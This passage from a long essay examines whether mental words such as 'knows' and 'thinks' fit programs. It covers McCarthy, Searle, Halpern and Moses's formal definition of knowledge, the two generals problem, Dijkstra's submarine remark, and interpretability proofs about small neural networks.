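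Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.48% of the verified programs on one set of problems and 14.82% on another failed hidden tests. Their example of how this can happen is a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least 0, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it. Some of the failures may have other causes, such as errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

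If a machine can construct a proof for about a dollar, programmers can put more of their effort into the specification, where careless use of mental words can also do harm. For example, a request that the drawing program "know when the user has finished" leaves open what happens when the cursor is outside the window, even though it sounds complete.

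## The case for mental words, and an exact meaning for "knows"

The word "know" does harm in a specification when nobody has defined it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued that people could define such words for machines and would often be worse off without them. The paper appeared four years after Dijkstra had called anthropomorphic terms a symptom of immaturity. It doesn't mention him, but it contains the strongest case against his ban.

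### Legitimate and useful

McCarthy considered it legitimate to apply a mental word such as "believes" to a machine if the word conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful to do so if it helps someone understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do or repair it. He wanted to judge each word separately for each machine. A program might, for example, have beliefs without having any beliefs about its beliefs. He refused to discuss objections that a machine must also do something else before any mental word can apply to it.

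The hardest case for him is a program whose complete text the programmer possesses. The text determines what the program will do in any environment, so beliefs may seem superfluous. McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing them anyway:

1. The programmer may know the text but be unable to observe the program's current state. What can be found out about that state may be easiest to express as a belief.
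2. Simulating the program and its environment may be a billion times too slow, or may require facts about the environment that nobody has.
3. Beliefs may lead to general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.
4. Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details of the text.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with finding faults.
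6. The difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

McCarthy's third reason for using mental words is that they can help people avoid following executions one by one, which is what Dijkstra thought such words made people do. Suppose a booking program sells a seat only if it believes the seat is free. If it wrongly believes that seat 12A is taken, it will refuse to sell 12A until that belief changes, however many customers ask and in whatever order. This conclusion covers an unlimited number of executions, but it depends on the rule that connects the belief with the sale, and somebody has to establish that rule from the program text.

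McCarthy also used Dijkstra's puzzle of the board with two missing corners as his example of creative reasoning, because the colours in the solution are not part of the problem. Beliefs are similar, since they don't appear in the program text and somebody has to introduce them. The colours lead to a proof because every domino must cover one square of each colour. A belief needs an equally firm connection with the program before it can lead to a proof.

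The fifth reason is easier to support with examples. The upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both guesses were wrong. The downstairs controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. Each description points to a different part of the house, so the mental words gave him a decent list of things to check. But a plumber could have made the same list by asking which sensor was reading low.

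McCarthy's better example is a time-sharing system, a large program that divides one computer among many users. The people who maintain it often didn't write it. If it won't run a user's program, it may believe that the user doesn't want to run anything, that the user has just had a turn, that the user's quota is exhausted or that the program needs something unavailable. A maintainer can test these guesses, for example by raising the quota, without understanding much about how the system works internally. Dijkstra's argument was about showing that a program is correct, which is little help to a maintainer who already knows that something has gone wrong.

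McCarthy himself thought that a description in terms of beliefs and goals is always highly incomplete, and that it doesn't fully predict behaviour even if the underlying machine is deterministic. By contrast, a programmer can ignore the transistors in a computer, because the values of the variables fully determine what happens next. So a mental description may be a good basis for a prediction, but it can't replace a proof.

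### A thermostat with three beliefs

McCarthy's most famous example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no belief to it about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy in person what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy named the same three beliefs, according to an anecdote of Searle's quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

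McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy. But he claimed one modest benefit, which is that the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, even though they measure and represent temperature in different ways. The description resembles a specification in that it leaves out how the device works.

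In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, which introduced the Chinese room argument against machine understanding, Searle (1980) objected to McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. He took McCarthy to mean that a thermostat, which Searle called a "hunk of metal on the wall", has beliefs in exactly the same sense as people do. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, and Searle saw no sign that a thermostat's could be. He also thought that if thermostats had beliefs, the mind would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could no longer explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. Searle said he was asserting this, not arguing for it. For him, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this must be false.

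In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machinery. His earlier paper had set conditions for ascribing them. A system's beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly as information comes in and be mostly consistent. The system should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Of two descriptions that explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so a stone has none. He also thought it was hard to ascribe beliefs to a car, though a car is more complex than a thermostat.

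This answers the charge that the mind would be everywhere, but it seems to make whether a thermostat has beliefs depend on who is describing it. McCarthy's reply allowed beliefs only if they are the best way to express what somebody knows about the system. A child can understand that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, while an engineer can describe the same thing better without beliefs. This is no problem if the word only has to be useful, but it is strange if the word has to be true, and Searle insisted that the difference between the mental and the non-mental can't be in the eye of the beholder.

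Searle had no objection to everyday mental words for machines. He thought it was natural to say that an automatic door "knows when to open", because tools are extensions of their users' purposes, but he denied that anything about minds follows from such talk. A programmer could accept everything Searle said and still use McCarthy's four guesses to find out why a job won't run.

In his reply, McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to thermostats with including 0 and 1 in the number system. He expanded on the comparison in *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983). Someone could insist that numbers begin at 2, because a person with nothing has nothing to count and a person with one thing doesn't need to count it, but mathematicians include 0 and 1 because the number system works better with them.

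Without zero, for example, the invariant of the summing loop would need an exception for the start of every execution. But zero is useful there because arithmetic already has exact rules, which would become more complicated without it. The comparison shows that a trivial case can belong in a good theory, but in 1979 McCarthy had no comparable theory of belief. He admitted his conditions were vague, and thought they should remain somewhat vague even after further work.

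### The queen that comes out early

McCarthy acknowledged that the philosopher Daniel Dennett held views very similar to his. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do, and McCarthy (1983) illustrated them with household devices in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the system's parts and the laws they obey, such as the way a metal strip in a thermostat bends as it warms. Someone who takes the design stance works from what the system is meant to do. For example, the owner of an alarm clock can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or circuits, as long as it isn't broken. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act on them rationally.

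Dennett's best-known example came from a designer of chess programs, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet no line of the program encoded anything like that belief.

Suppose a program scores a position higher when its own pieces have more possible moves. After each side has moved the pawn in front of its king two squares, White's queen has 4 possible moves. Moving it to the right-hand edge of the board gives it 13, while moving a knight to its usual square only takes the knight from 3 to 5. The rule for counting moves doesn't mention the queen or the opening, but the program will probably bring its queen out early in game after game.

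A reader of the program text would see a rule about counting and might not notice what it leads to. The mental description states a pattern across many games without following any of them. Unlike Dijkstra's lazy stones, it can also be tested, because the designer attributed the belief to the program before the next game, and the program's play could have proved him wrong. It still doesn't pass Dijkstra's own test, because nobody has shown that the queen comes out early in every game. A description with exceptions can still help an opponent, but it isn't enough for someone who has to guarantee that two processes never use a printer at the same time.

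Commenting on an earlier discussion by Dennett, McCarthy thought it ascribed too much to chess programs. He said that their beliefs were almost always about particular positions, and that they believed almost no general propositions about chess. "I should get my queen out early" is a general proposition, so by McCarthy's stricter standard it might be better to say that the program prefers a queen move in each opening position. Both descriptions predict the same games, but a programmer who wants to change the program and takes the general belief literally may look for a rule about queens that doesn't exist.

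### What a process knows

Engineers who design networks often use the word "know". When a computer sends a packet of data, the receiver returns an acknowledgement. Engineers will say that once the sender has the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses found it ironic that designers reasoned this way but left the word out of their proofs, and gave it an exact definition in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990).

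A process's local state is what it has stored at a given moment. The process "knows" a fact at that moment if the fact holds at every moment, in every possible execution, at which the process has the same local state. In symbols, if s(r, t) is the process's local state at time t in execution r, then the process knows F at (r, t) exactly when F holds at every (r′, t′) for which s(r′, t′) = s(r, t).

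For the packet, this gives:

| Sender's local state | What may have happened to the packet | Does the sender know that it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sent, no acknowledgement yet | It is on its way, it was lost, or it arrived and the acknowledgement hasn't come back | No |
| Acknowledgement received | It arrived | Yes |

The second row is true only if acknowledgements identify the packet they are for. Suppose they don't, and the sender resends the first packet before an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver acknowledges both copies. After the first acknowledgement, the sender sends the second packet, which gets lost. Then the other acknowledgement of the first packet arrives. The sender is now in the state "acknowledgement received", although the second packet never arrived. So by the definition, a sender in that state doesn't know that the second packet has arrived, even in executions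 where it has. An engineer who said that it "knows" would be demonstrably wrong.

The definition also applies to the printer. Halpern and Moses allow knowledge to depend on something other than the full local state, such as only the place a process has reached in its program. With the lines in Peterson's order, the two processes are never at the printer at the same time, so whenever process 0 is there, it knows that process 1 isn't. If the first two lines are swapped, process 0 never knows this, even in an execution where process 1 stays away from the printer, because in another execution both processes are there at once.

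Under this definition, saying that a process in a certain local state knows a fact means that, in every execution, the fact holds whenever the process is in that state. This statement is an invariant, so one can prove it in the same way as the invariants for the printer.

The word still differs from everyday "know" in several ways. Halpern and Moses point out that a process need not be "aware" of what it knows, or compute anything to know it. A process that stores the product of two enormous primes knows what the two primes are, because they are the same in every execution where it stores that product. It may have no practical way to find them, and the security of some codes depends on this difficulty. Halpern and Moses accept that such purposes require a definition that takes computing power into account.

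Knowledge in their sense is also always true, unlike McCarthy's beliefs, because the present moment is one of the moments at which the fact must hold. If somebody may hold a candle under the thermostat, the thermostat can be in its "too hot" state while the room is cool, so it can believe that the room is too hot but never know it. If the possible executions exclude candles and faulty sensors, a thermostat in that state does know that the room is too hot. Anyone who uses the definition therefore has to specify which faults and interference are possible.

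A definition of "knows" also has to specify what the knowledge depends on. If it depends on the current local state, a process can forget, because two different pasts may lead to the same state. If it depends on everything the process has seen, the process never forgets. Halpern and Moses often use the second definition to show that a task is impossible, since a process that can't do something with its complete history can't do it at all. Katz and Taubenfeld (1986), in *What processes know*, also concluded that several definitions are reasonable. "Knows" therefore has several exact meanings, and anyone writing a proof has to choose one.

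### Two generals and a messenger

Sometimes it matters whether one process knows what another knows. Halpern and Moses introduce this with a puzzle about muddy children. In its simplest version, two children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's mud but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that they themselves are muddy. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes, because each has worked out that the other would have said yes the first time if they had seen a clean forehead.

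The father told the children something both could already see. But before he spoke, neither knew that the other knew it, and they couldn't have worked out the answer without knowing that.

Computers that communicate through an unreliable network have a harder problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray illustrated with a story about two generals. They are camped on hills on either side of a valley held by the enemy. If both attack at once they will win, but either would lose alone. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. General A sends a message proposing to attack at dawn, and that night every messenger gets through.

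| Message delivered | What its receiver now knows | What its sender doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from A to B | A has proposed the attack | That B knows this |
| 2, from B to A | B knows of the proposal | That A knows that B knows |
| 3, from A to B | A knows that B knows | That B knows that A knows that B knows |
| 4, from B to A | B knows that A knows that B knows | That A knows all this |

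The first row follows from the definition. When the first message arrives, A is in the same local state as if the enemy had captured the messenger. In that other execution B has heard nothing, so A doesn't know that B knows. The same reasoning applies to the sender of every later message. Each delivery adds exactly one level of "knows that the other knows". If the first messenger sets out at six in the evening, the generals will have twelve levels by six in the morning.

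Common knowledge means having every level, without end. The two children needed only two levels, but no finite number is enough for the generals. Suppose they had a plan under which they sometimes attack and never attack alone. Among the executions in which they attack, choose one with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must have arrived, because the generals won't attack without communicating. Now consider the execution in which the last of these messages, and any that follow it, get lost. The sender can't tell the difference and attacks, so the other general must attack too. But then they attack with fewer delivered messages than the minimum, which is a contradiction.

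This argument doesn't need the word "knows", and Halpern and Moses credit an earlier proof that didn't use the word to Yemini and Cohen. Halpern and Moses explained the result and generalized it. Under a plan that works, a general who attacks is in a local state that occurs only when both attack, so he knows that both are attacking. This is true of both generals in every execution, so each also knows that the other knows it, and so on. Attacking together therefore requires common knowledge. Halpern and Moses then proved that messages that may get lost never make anything common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without them. If everyone has access to the same clock, for example, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, with or without messages. The only safe plan for the generals is therefore never to attack.

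This explains why adding another round of acknowledgements can't solve the problem, so engineers needn't look for a cleverer exchange of messages. They can still accept a small risk. If A sends ten messengers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of capture, and then attacks regardless, he will attack alone about once in ten billion attempts. Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms of common knowledge that real systems can often reach, such as one for actions guaranteed to happen within a limited time of each other.

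### How processes learn

In *How processes learn* (1986), K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra asked what has to happen before a process can know something. They defined knowledge in much the same way as Halpern and Moses: a process knows a fact if the fact holds in every computation that is indistinguishable, for that process, from the current one.

From this, Chandy and Misra proved that if process q doesn't know a fact, and process p later knows that q knows it, then information must have passed from q to p in the meantime, perhaps through other processes. The second row of the generals' table is an example, since A can't know that B has heard of the plan until information from B reaches A.

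The theorem is useful for checking designs. Suppose a company wants its main computer to delete a file only when it knows that a backup computer knows the file's contents. If the backup didn't know them at first, any correct design must include a message, direct or indirect, from the backup to the main computer. If a design lacks that message, an engineer can reject it without tracing any executions.

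Losing knowledge also requires communication. Suppose p knows that q's flag is up. If q could lower the flag without first hearing from p, the flag could be down while p's local state was unchanged, so p wouldn't have known that it was up. p can therefore know this only while q needs a message from p before lowering the flag. In Peterson's algorithm, each process can lower its flag as soon as it has finished printing, so a process that has only read the other's flag as true doesn't know afterwards that the flag is still up.

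Chandy and Misra advocated "nonoperational reasoning", which was also Dijkstra's aim, but they used a verb that he wanted to ban. They acknowledged that "learn" was an anthropomorphic term, and a 1985 version of the paper thanks Dijkstra, among others, for comments. The final version appeared in the first issue of *Distributed Computing*, which also contains a paper by Dijkstra, according to VLDB's *Distributed Computing, Volume 1* (1986). He almost certainly knew of their vocabulary when he proposed the fines in 1988, though none of this shows that he approved of it.

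### A word that meets Dijkstra's standard

Dijkstra's main argument was that mental words make programmers think of a program as a sequence of events. But Halpern and Moses define "knows" in terms of all possible executions at once, so nobody has to follow any of them. Under this definition, someone who claims that the sender knows the packet has arrived has to show that no possible execution puts the sender in the same local state without the packet having arrived. Dijkstra wanted programmers to reason about programs in this way.

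Halpern and Moses even thought that avoiding the word had made proofs worse, because authors had buried simple intuitions about knowledge in combinatorial arguments that were hard to follow. They didn't test this on readers. But the theory has also produced new methods. Moses and Tuttle, in *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge*, used it to derive protocols from specifications for a large class of problems in which processors must act at the same moment. These protocols are optimal for every input and every pattern of faults. Dijkstra thought programmers should work this way, deriving a program from its specification. The subject is still taught, and a University of Washington class on distributed systems covered it in April 2026, according to the notes for *Lecture 9* (2026).

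Dijkstra could reply that the proofs depend only on the definition of "knows", so the word itself is unnecessary. If "the sender knows that the packet arrived" becomes "the sender's local state implies that the packet arrived", every proof still holds, just as the proofs about the dining philosophers hold if "hungry" becomes "in state 1". This is correct, but it doesn't show that the word does harm. The plainer phrase also becomes awkward when claims about knowledge are nested, as in "A's local state implies that B's local state implies that A's local state implies that B has the message".

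His complaint about connotations is more serious. A programmer who hears that a process knows two prime factors may assume that it can use them. The definition prevents this mistake only if the programmer remembers it. That is a reason to state the definition wherever "knows" appears in a proof, although doing so is more work than banning the word or using it casually.

The definition also covers only "knows". Halpern and Moses's theory doesn't define "wants" or "tries", and McCarthy's conditions for belief are too vague to use in a proof. A programmer who says that a process knows the printer is free can give colleagues an invariant to check, but would still have to explain what it means for the process to want the printer. The definition also needs a clear account of which executions are possible. Engineers can give one for a network protocol because they wrote the rules that each process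 follows, but tests of whether a language model knows something have to rely on other criteria.

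## Can submarines swim?

Halpern and Moses could prove what a process knows because they had first defined "knows". There is no agreed definition of "think", and Dijkstra refused to discuss whether machines can do it, saying one might as well ask whether submarines can swim. The remark is easy to misread because it is short enough to quote without its context.

### Where the remark comes from

The earliest dated version of the comparison is an aside in *The fruits of misunderstanding*, from 19 May 1983. That morning Dijkstra had declined to write a popular article on whether machines can think, and had told the editor that the question was like asking whether submarines can swim. The editor, a social scientist, was unmoved and found the submarine question very interesting too.

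Six months later, Dijkstra used the comparison against Alan Turing in *On IPW's*, a paper for a panel on computers and society. He regretted that "even" Turing had let himself be drawn into the discussion. People usually cite the version in *The threats to computing science*, his keynote address in Austin in November 1984. There he complained that Turing had looked for criteria to settle the question, and named Turing and von Neumann as founders who had confused the field. In his 1985 lecture to the philosophers in Texas, he recommended the comparison as the way to deal with anyone who raises the question.

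Dijkstra told the editor story again in EWD1056, a Dutch note whose number places it after his 1988 talk. Its translator, van Tuyl (2012), in *[Off-topic] How unimportant it is whether submarines can swim (EWD1056)*, announced an English version to a programmers' mailing list. In this version the editor is a sociologist who wrote back, whereas in the 1983 version the whole exchange seems to have taken place within a day.

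| Date | Occasion | How Dijkstra compared the two questions |
|---|---|---|
| May 1983 | Aside in an essay | Equally "ill-posed and uninteresting" |
| November 1983 | Panel discussion | "just as relevant and just as meaningful" |
| November 1984 | Keynote address | "about as relevant" |
| September 1985 | Lecture to philosophers | "just as relevant" |
| After the 1988 talk | Dutch note | Equally unimportant (in translation) |

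Many people know a different wording, in which the question about computers is "no more interesting than" the one about submarines. The University of Scranton's *Memorable Quotes from Edsger Dijkstra (1930-2002)* gives it without a source, and the phrase is in none of the four English texts. This wording is close to the May 1983 version but leaves out "ill-posed", the best clue to what Dijkstra meant.

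Dijkstra didn't use the comparison in his attacks on anthropomorphic terms in 1975 and 1977, though it would have fitted well there. Some people associate it with the linguist Noam Chomsky. Six days after Dijkstra's death, palma (2002) suggested in *on subs and witticism*, a mailing list post, that the idea might be Chomsky's, but gave no reference. Quotewise, a quotation website, attributes a similar remark to Chomsky without a date or source. Chomsky may have thought of it first, but Dijkstra has the better claim unless somebody produces a text from before May 1983.

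### A word, a performance or a denial

Dijkstra's remark may mean that the dispute is only about a word. People who know how a submarine moves through the water agree on the facts, and whether they call it swimming depends on how broadly they use the verb. He may instead have meant that only performance matters, since a navy cares how fast and how deep a submarine can go, not whether that counts as swimming. Or he may have been saying sarcastically that machines don't think, just as submarines obviously don't swim.

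Dijkstra's own words best fit the reading that the dispute is about a word. A question is ill-posed if it has no definite answer as it stands, for example because nobody has said what would count as a yes. "Just as meaningful" also supports this reading. "Relevant" and "unimportant" are weaker evidence, because a clear question can be irrelevant. Dijkstra never explicitly wrote that the dispute was about usage, but this reading fits all five versions.

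Dijkstra's writings give less support to the view that only performance matters. In the 1984 keynote, he called the computer a handy device for implementing "any thinkable mechanism", and said the key question was which mechanisms people can think of without getting lost in complexities of their own making. He was more interested in the programmer's thinking than in what the machine could do. In *On IPW’s*, he joked that his home computer generated prayers, like a Tibetan prayer wheel but with much greater productivity, and that in the jargon of the day it should be called an "intelligent prayer wheel". The joke works only if there is more to praying than producing prayers.

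Dijkstra doesn't say in any version of the remark that machines don't think. He treats the question as ill-posed, which makes "no" as poor an answer as "yes", so quoting the remark as a denial misreads it. He probably did believe that machines don't think, given that he considered any analogy between a person and a thing negligible and mocked efforts to blur the distinction between man and machine.

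The editor's answer was better than Dijkstra acknowledged. If the question is how far people stretch a word, it is about people, and a social scientist has good reason to find it interesting.

### Turing's dismissal

Dijkstra's complaint about Turing was partly unfair, because Turing had already dismissed the question of whether machines can think. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with that question. Turing pointed out that if the answer depended on how people normally use "machine" and "think", the way to find it would be a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll, which he thought was absurd. Later in the paper he called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

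Whether submarines swim depends only on whether English speakers use the verb for them, so a Gallup poll could settle the question. If Dijkstra meant that whether machines can think is the same kind of question, a poll could settle that too. Turing wasn't willing to leave the matter to usage, so he replaced the question with another.

Turing started from a party game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out from their written answers which is which. In his version, the interrogator has to tell a computer from a person. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. An experiment could disprove this prediction, but not the claim that "machines will think". The Stanford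 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the new question as more precise than the old one, but only "somehow" related to it.

Turing and Dijkstra both set aside the question of whether machines can think. Turing replaced it with another question about machines, while Dijkstra wanted computing scientists to work on something else.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction. *How to Pass a Turing Test* treats the use of words and educated opinion as two separate matters. The first can change without the second, as when people say that a laptop is asleep without believing that it sleeps. Whether submarines swim is almost entirely a question about the use of words, since English speakers could begin to say that they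 do without changing their minds about anything.

Turing's dismissal didn't end the discussion either. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009), Dennett wrote that Turing intended the imitation game as a "conversation-stopper", but that it set off more than half a century of debate. In the same book, Epstein predicted that the debate would end once a sceptic found himself having it with a computer, but it has continued even though anyone can now have it with a chatbot.

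### Flying in English, swimming in Russian

*Fair play for machines* (2013), a blog post, quotes a reader's summary of what Chomsky wrote in his book *Powers and Prospects*. According to the summary, Chomsky took Turing's dismissal to mean that whether machines can think is a matter of decision, not fact, like whether an aeroplane can fly. A remark that Quotewise attributes to him makes the same point about submarines, saying that if you call what they do swimming, then robots will think. But the remark begins by calling thinking "a human feature", which sounds more like a denial that machines can think.

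The submarine and aeroplane comparisons have the same logic, but they suggest opposite answers because English speakers say that aeroplanes fly and don't say that submarines swim. If Dijkstra had asked whether aeroplanes can fly, hardly anyone would have thought he was denying that machines think.

The answer also changes from one language to another. The ordinary Russian verb for swimming, *plavat'*, applies to people, fish, ships and submarines, so a Russian who heard Dijkstra's question with this verb could say yes. In Dijkstra's native Dutch, people and fish *zwemmen* while vessels *varen*, so the natural answer is no, as in English. A Russian engineer and a Dutch one could give these opposite answers without disagreeing about any submarine, which is good evidence that the question about swimming concerns only a word.

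Translation is a less decisive test for thinking than for swimming. Even if a language had a single everyday verb for what people do when they solve a problem and for what computers do, its speakers could still ask whether anything that happens in the computer is like what happens in a person. Russian speakers can also ask whether a submarine moves through the water as a fish does, but everyone already knows the answer.

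*Fair play for machines* objects that Turing was not just making a point about usage. It says he hid the computer from the interrogator because he wanted people to judge machines without prejudice. He had complained a few years earlier that people excuse a mathematician's blunders but would probably show a machine "no mercy". The post also doubts that anyone decides such questions, since attitudes change gradually across a society. It is probably right about Turing's motives, but usage can be a matter of convention even if nobody decided it, as when we say that aeroplanes fly.

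### What depends on the answer

Someone who knows how a submarine's propeller drives it, and how fast, deep and far it can go, learns nothing more from being told that it swims. The comparison with thinking is fair only if someone who knows what a machine does and how it does it also learns nothing more from being told that it thinks.

Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, would deny this. He accused Turing of equivocating at the start, because Turing proposed to consider whether machines can think and then considered whether they can do what thinkers do. A machine's performance is observable, but Harnad regards thinking as an internal state. If he is right, we might know everything about a machine's performance and still not know whether it thinks, whereas no comparable fact about swimming would remain unknown. In his remark, Dijkstra simply assumes that there is no further fact about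 thinking.

Even people who take no view on internal states use mental words to make predictions. If a colleague knows the way to the station, people expect her to find it from a different street, cope with a closed road and notice when a taxi driver takes a wrong turn. Someone told that a program knows the way may expect the same of it, even though it may have stored only one list of turns. "Swims" also has implications, such as getting tired and needing to breathe, but nobody expects these of a submarine because people know how it differs from a swimmer.

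*Fair play for machines* contains an inference of this kind. It argues that because everyone judges Ken Jennings intelligent for his success at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM's computer Watson beat him, people should treat Watson as intelligent too. But people who call Jennings intelligent also expect that he can learn a new board game or explain a joke, and winning a quiz gives much less reason to expect this of Watson. The post then draws the moral conclusion that machines deserve recognition for their contributions, though no one thinks a submarine deserves recognition for swimming.

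Someone defending Dijkstra could reply that people should drop the word "knows" and ask directly what the program will do. Will it find the station from a different street? Will it find another route if a road is closed? Anyone can check the answers, and a person who has them doesn't also need to know whether the program "knows" the way. Similarly, whether Watson can learn a board game is a better question than whether it is intelligent. Turing took this approach when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with his imitation game.

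This is a good reply as far as predictions go, but it requires somebody to think of the right questions. "Knows the way" suggests an open-ended list of them, and a tester who has stopped using the phrase may never think to ask about the closed road. McCarthy's talk of what his thermostats believed was similarly useful because it gave him a list of things to check.

The reply works less well for moral claims. If somebody says it would be wrong to switch off a machine that thinks, the defender can ask why thinking makes it wrong. The answer may be that the machine would suffer. That claim is more precise and doesn't use "thinks", but "suffers" is a mental word too, and it is far from clear which test of performance could replace it. Dijkstra was concerned with whether programs are correct, which can be judged without knowing whether they suffer, but his submarine comparison gives no reason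 to believe that the question of suffering is only about a word.

### Hinton and Chomsky

The remark has come up again in arguments about language models. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has repeatedly said that these models understand meaning and are the best approximation of the human brain so far. Jelinek responds in *Hinton versus Chomsky*, subtitled "Can Submarines Swim?", by returning to Chomsky's criticism of such claims. The question counts against Hinton here because English-speaking readers will answer no.

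Hinton's supporters could use the same comparison. A language model can explain a contract correctly whether or not anyone calls that understanding, just as a submarine can cross an ocean whatever we call its movement.

Neither use does much to settle the dispute. If Hinton means only that "understand" is a suitable word for what the models do, the remark applies equally to him and to anyone who calls the word unsuitable. But his comparison with the brain is a claim about how two things work. Researchers can look for evidence for or against it, and whether it is true doesn't depend on whether it is stated in Russian or English.

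## Applying the objections to systems nobody wrote

Dijkstra's arguments were about programs that people had written. He could assume that someone had chosen every line and could state what the program was for, and that any fault was that person's error. None of these assumptions holds for the weights of a language model. Each of his arguments depends on a different one, so some apply to learned systems much better than others.

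### A formula that nobody derived

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra recommended viewing a program as a formula, usually an elaborate one, that the programmer has to derive. A trained network fits this description better than most programs. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the results and repeats this in the next layer. The weights and the software that applies them determine what the network computes for every possible input, just as a program text determines every execution. So it still makes sense, at least in principle, to reason about a huge set of cases from the set's definition.

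A network has no such derivation. Dijkstra wanted students to design programs and proofs "hand in hand", and whoever writes the summing loop that way knows why `k` starts at 0. Nobody has a reason of this kind for any single weight in a language model. Its value was set during training because it reduced the error. Anyone who wants a proof has to work out afterwards what the weights do.

Researchers have managed this for very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where 100 plus 50 gives 37. The network trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs but got nearly all the others right.

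Nobody told the network how to add, and it doesn't do it the way people do. It places the numbers around a circle, where adding means turning. A turn of 113 places leads back to the start, so the remainder needs no separate step. The network calculates with sines and cosines, which give the position of a point on a circle:

1. It converts each number into a point. For the number a, this is the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a fixed whole number. Raising a by 1 moves the point by k places out of 113.
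2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for their sum, using two formulas from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives every possible answer c a score, cos(w(a + b − c)), which it gets from the point for the sum by a similar formula. The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less.
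4. It does all this for several values of k, adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

The last step is necessary because a single value of k hardly distinguishes the right answer from some wrong ones. The network mainly used five values of k. The table shows the scores of the right answer and of an answer that is wrong by 8, with the simplification that all five values count equally.

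| k | Right answer | Answer wrong by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

With k = 14 alone, the two answers are almost tied. With all five values, the right answer wins easily.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the network. They replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with values calculated from simple formulas in sines and cosines. The error rose by 3%, and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five values of k from the output increased the error significantly, while removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70%. An account that was merely plausible would probably fail these tests.

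Their account described what goes into the middle layer and what comes out, but not how the layer computes one from the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this computation for a variant of the network that uses 59 instead of 113. This variant first averages the points for a and b, which gives a point in the direction of half the combined angle, so the middle layer has to double the angle. Yip and colleagues found that each unit contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle. Together, the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, and that area is proportional to the score in step 3.

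With this explanation, they could bound the layer's error without trying every input. That is reasoning from the text in Dijkstra's sense, although a programmer could write `(a + b) % 59` in a few seconds and hardly anyone would ask for a proof.

### What a proof costs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much work such proofs take. They trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The networks all use roughly the same method. They give each number a weight that is multiplied by about 3.4 with each increase of one, so 50 counts about 3.4 times as much as 49, and they copy the number with the most weight to the output.

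Gross and colleagues then proved lower limits on the share of lists that the networks get right. The last column of the table gives the approximate increase in computation for lists of five numbers, based on their formulas.

| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average | Cost with a fifth number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 2^47, or about 141 trillion | 99.92% | 80 times as high |
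| Run it only on lists with at most three different numbers | 2^25, or about 34 million | 95.31% | 1.6 times as high |
| Treat many of those lists together | 2^21, or about 2 million | 70.2% | 1.2 times as high |

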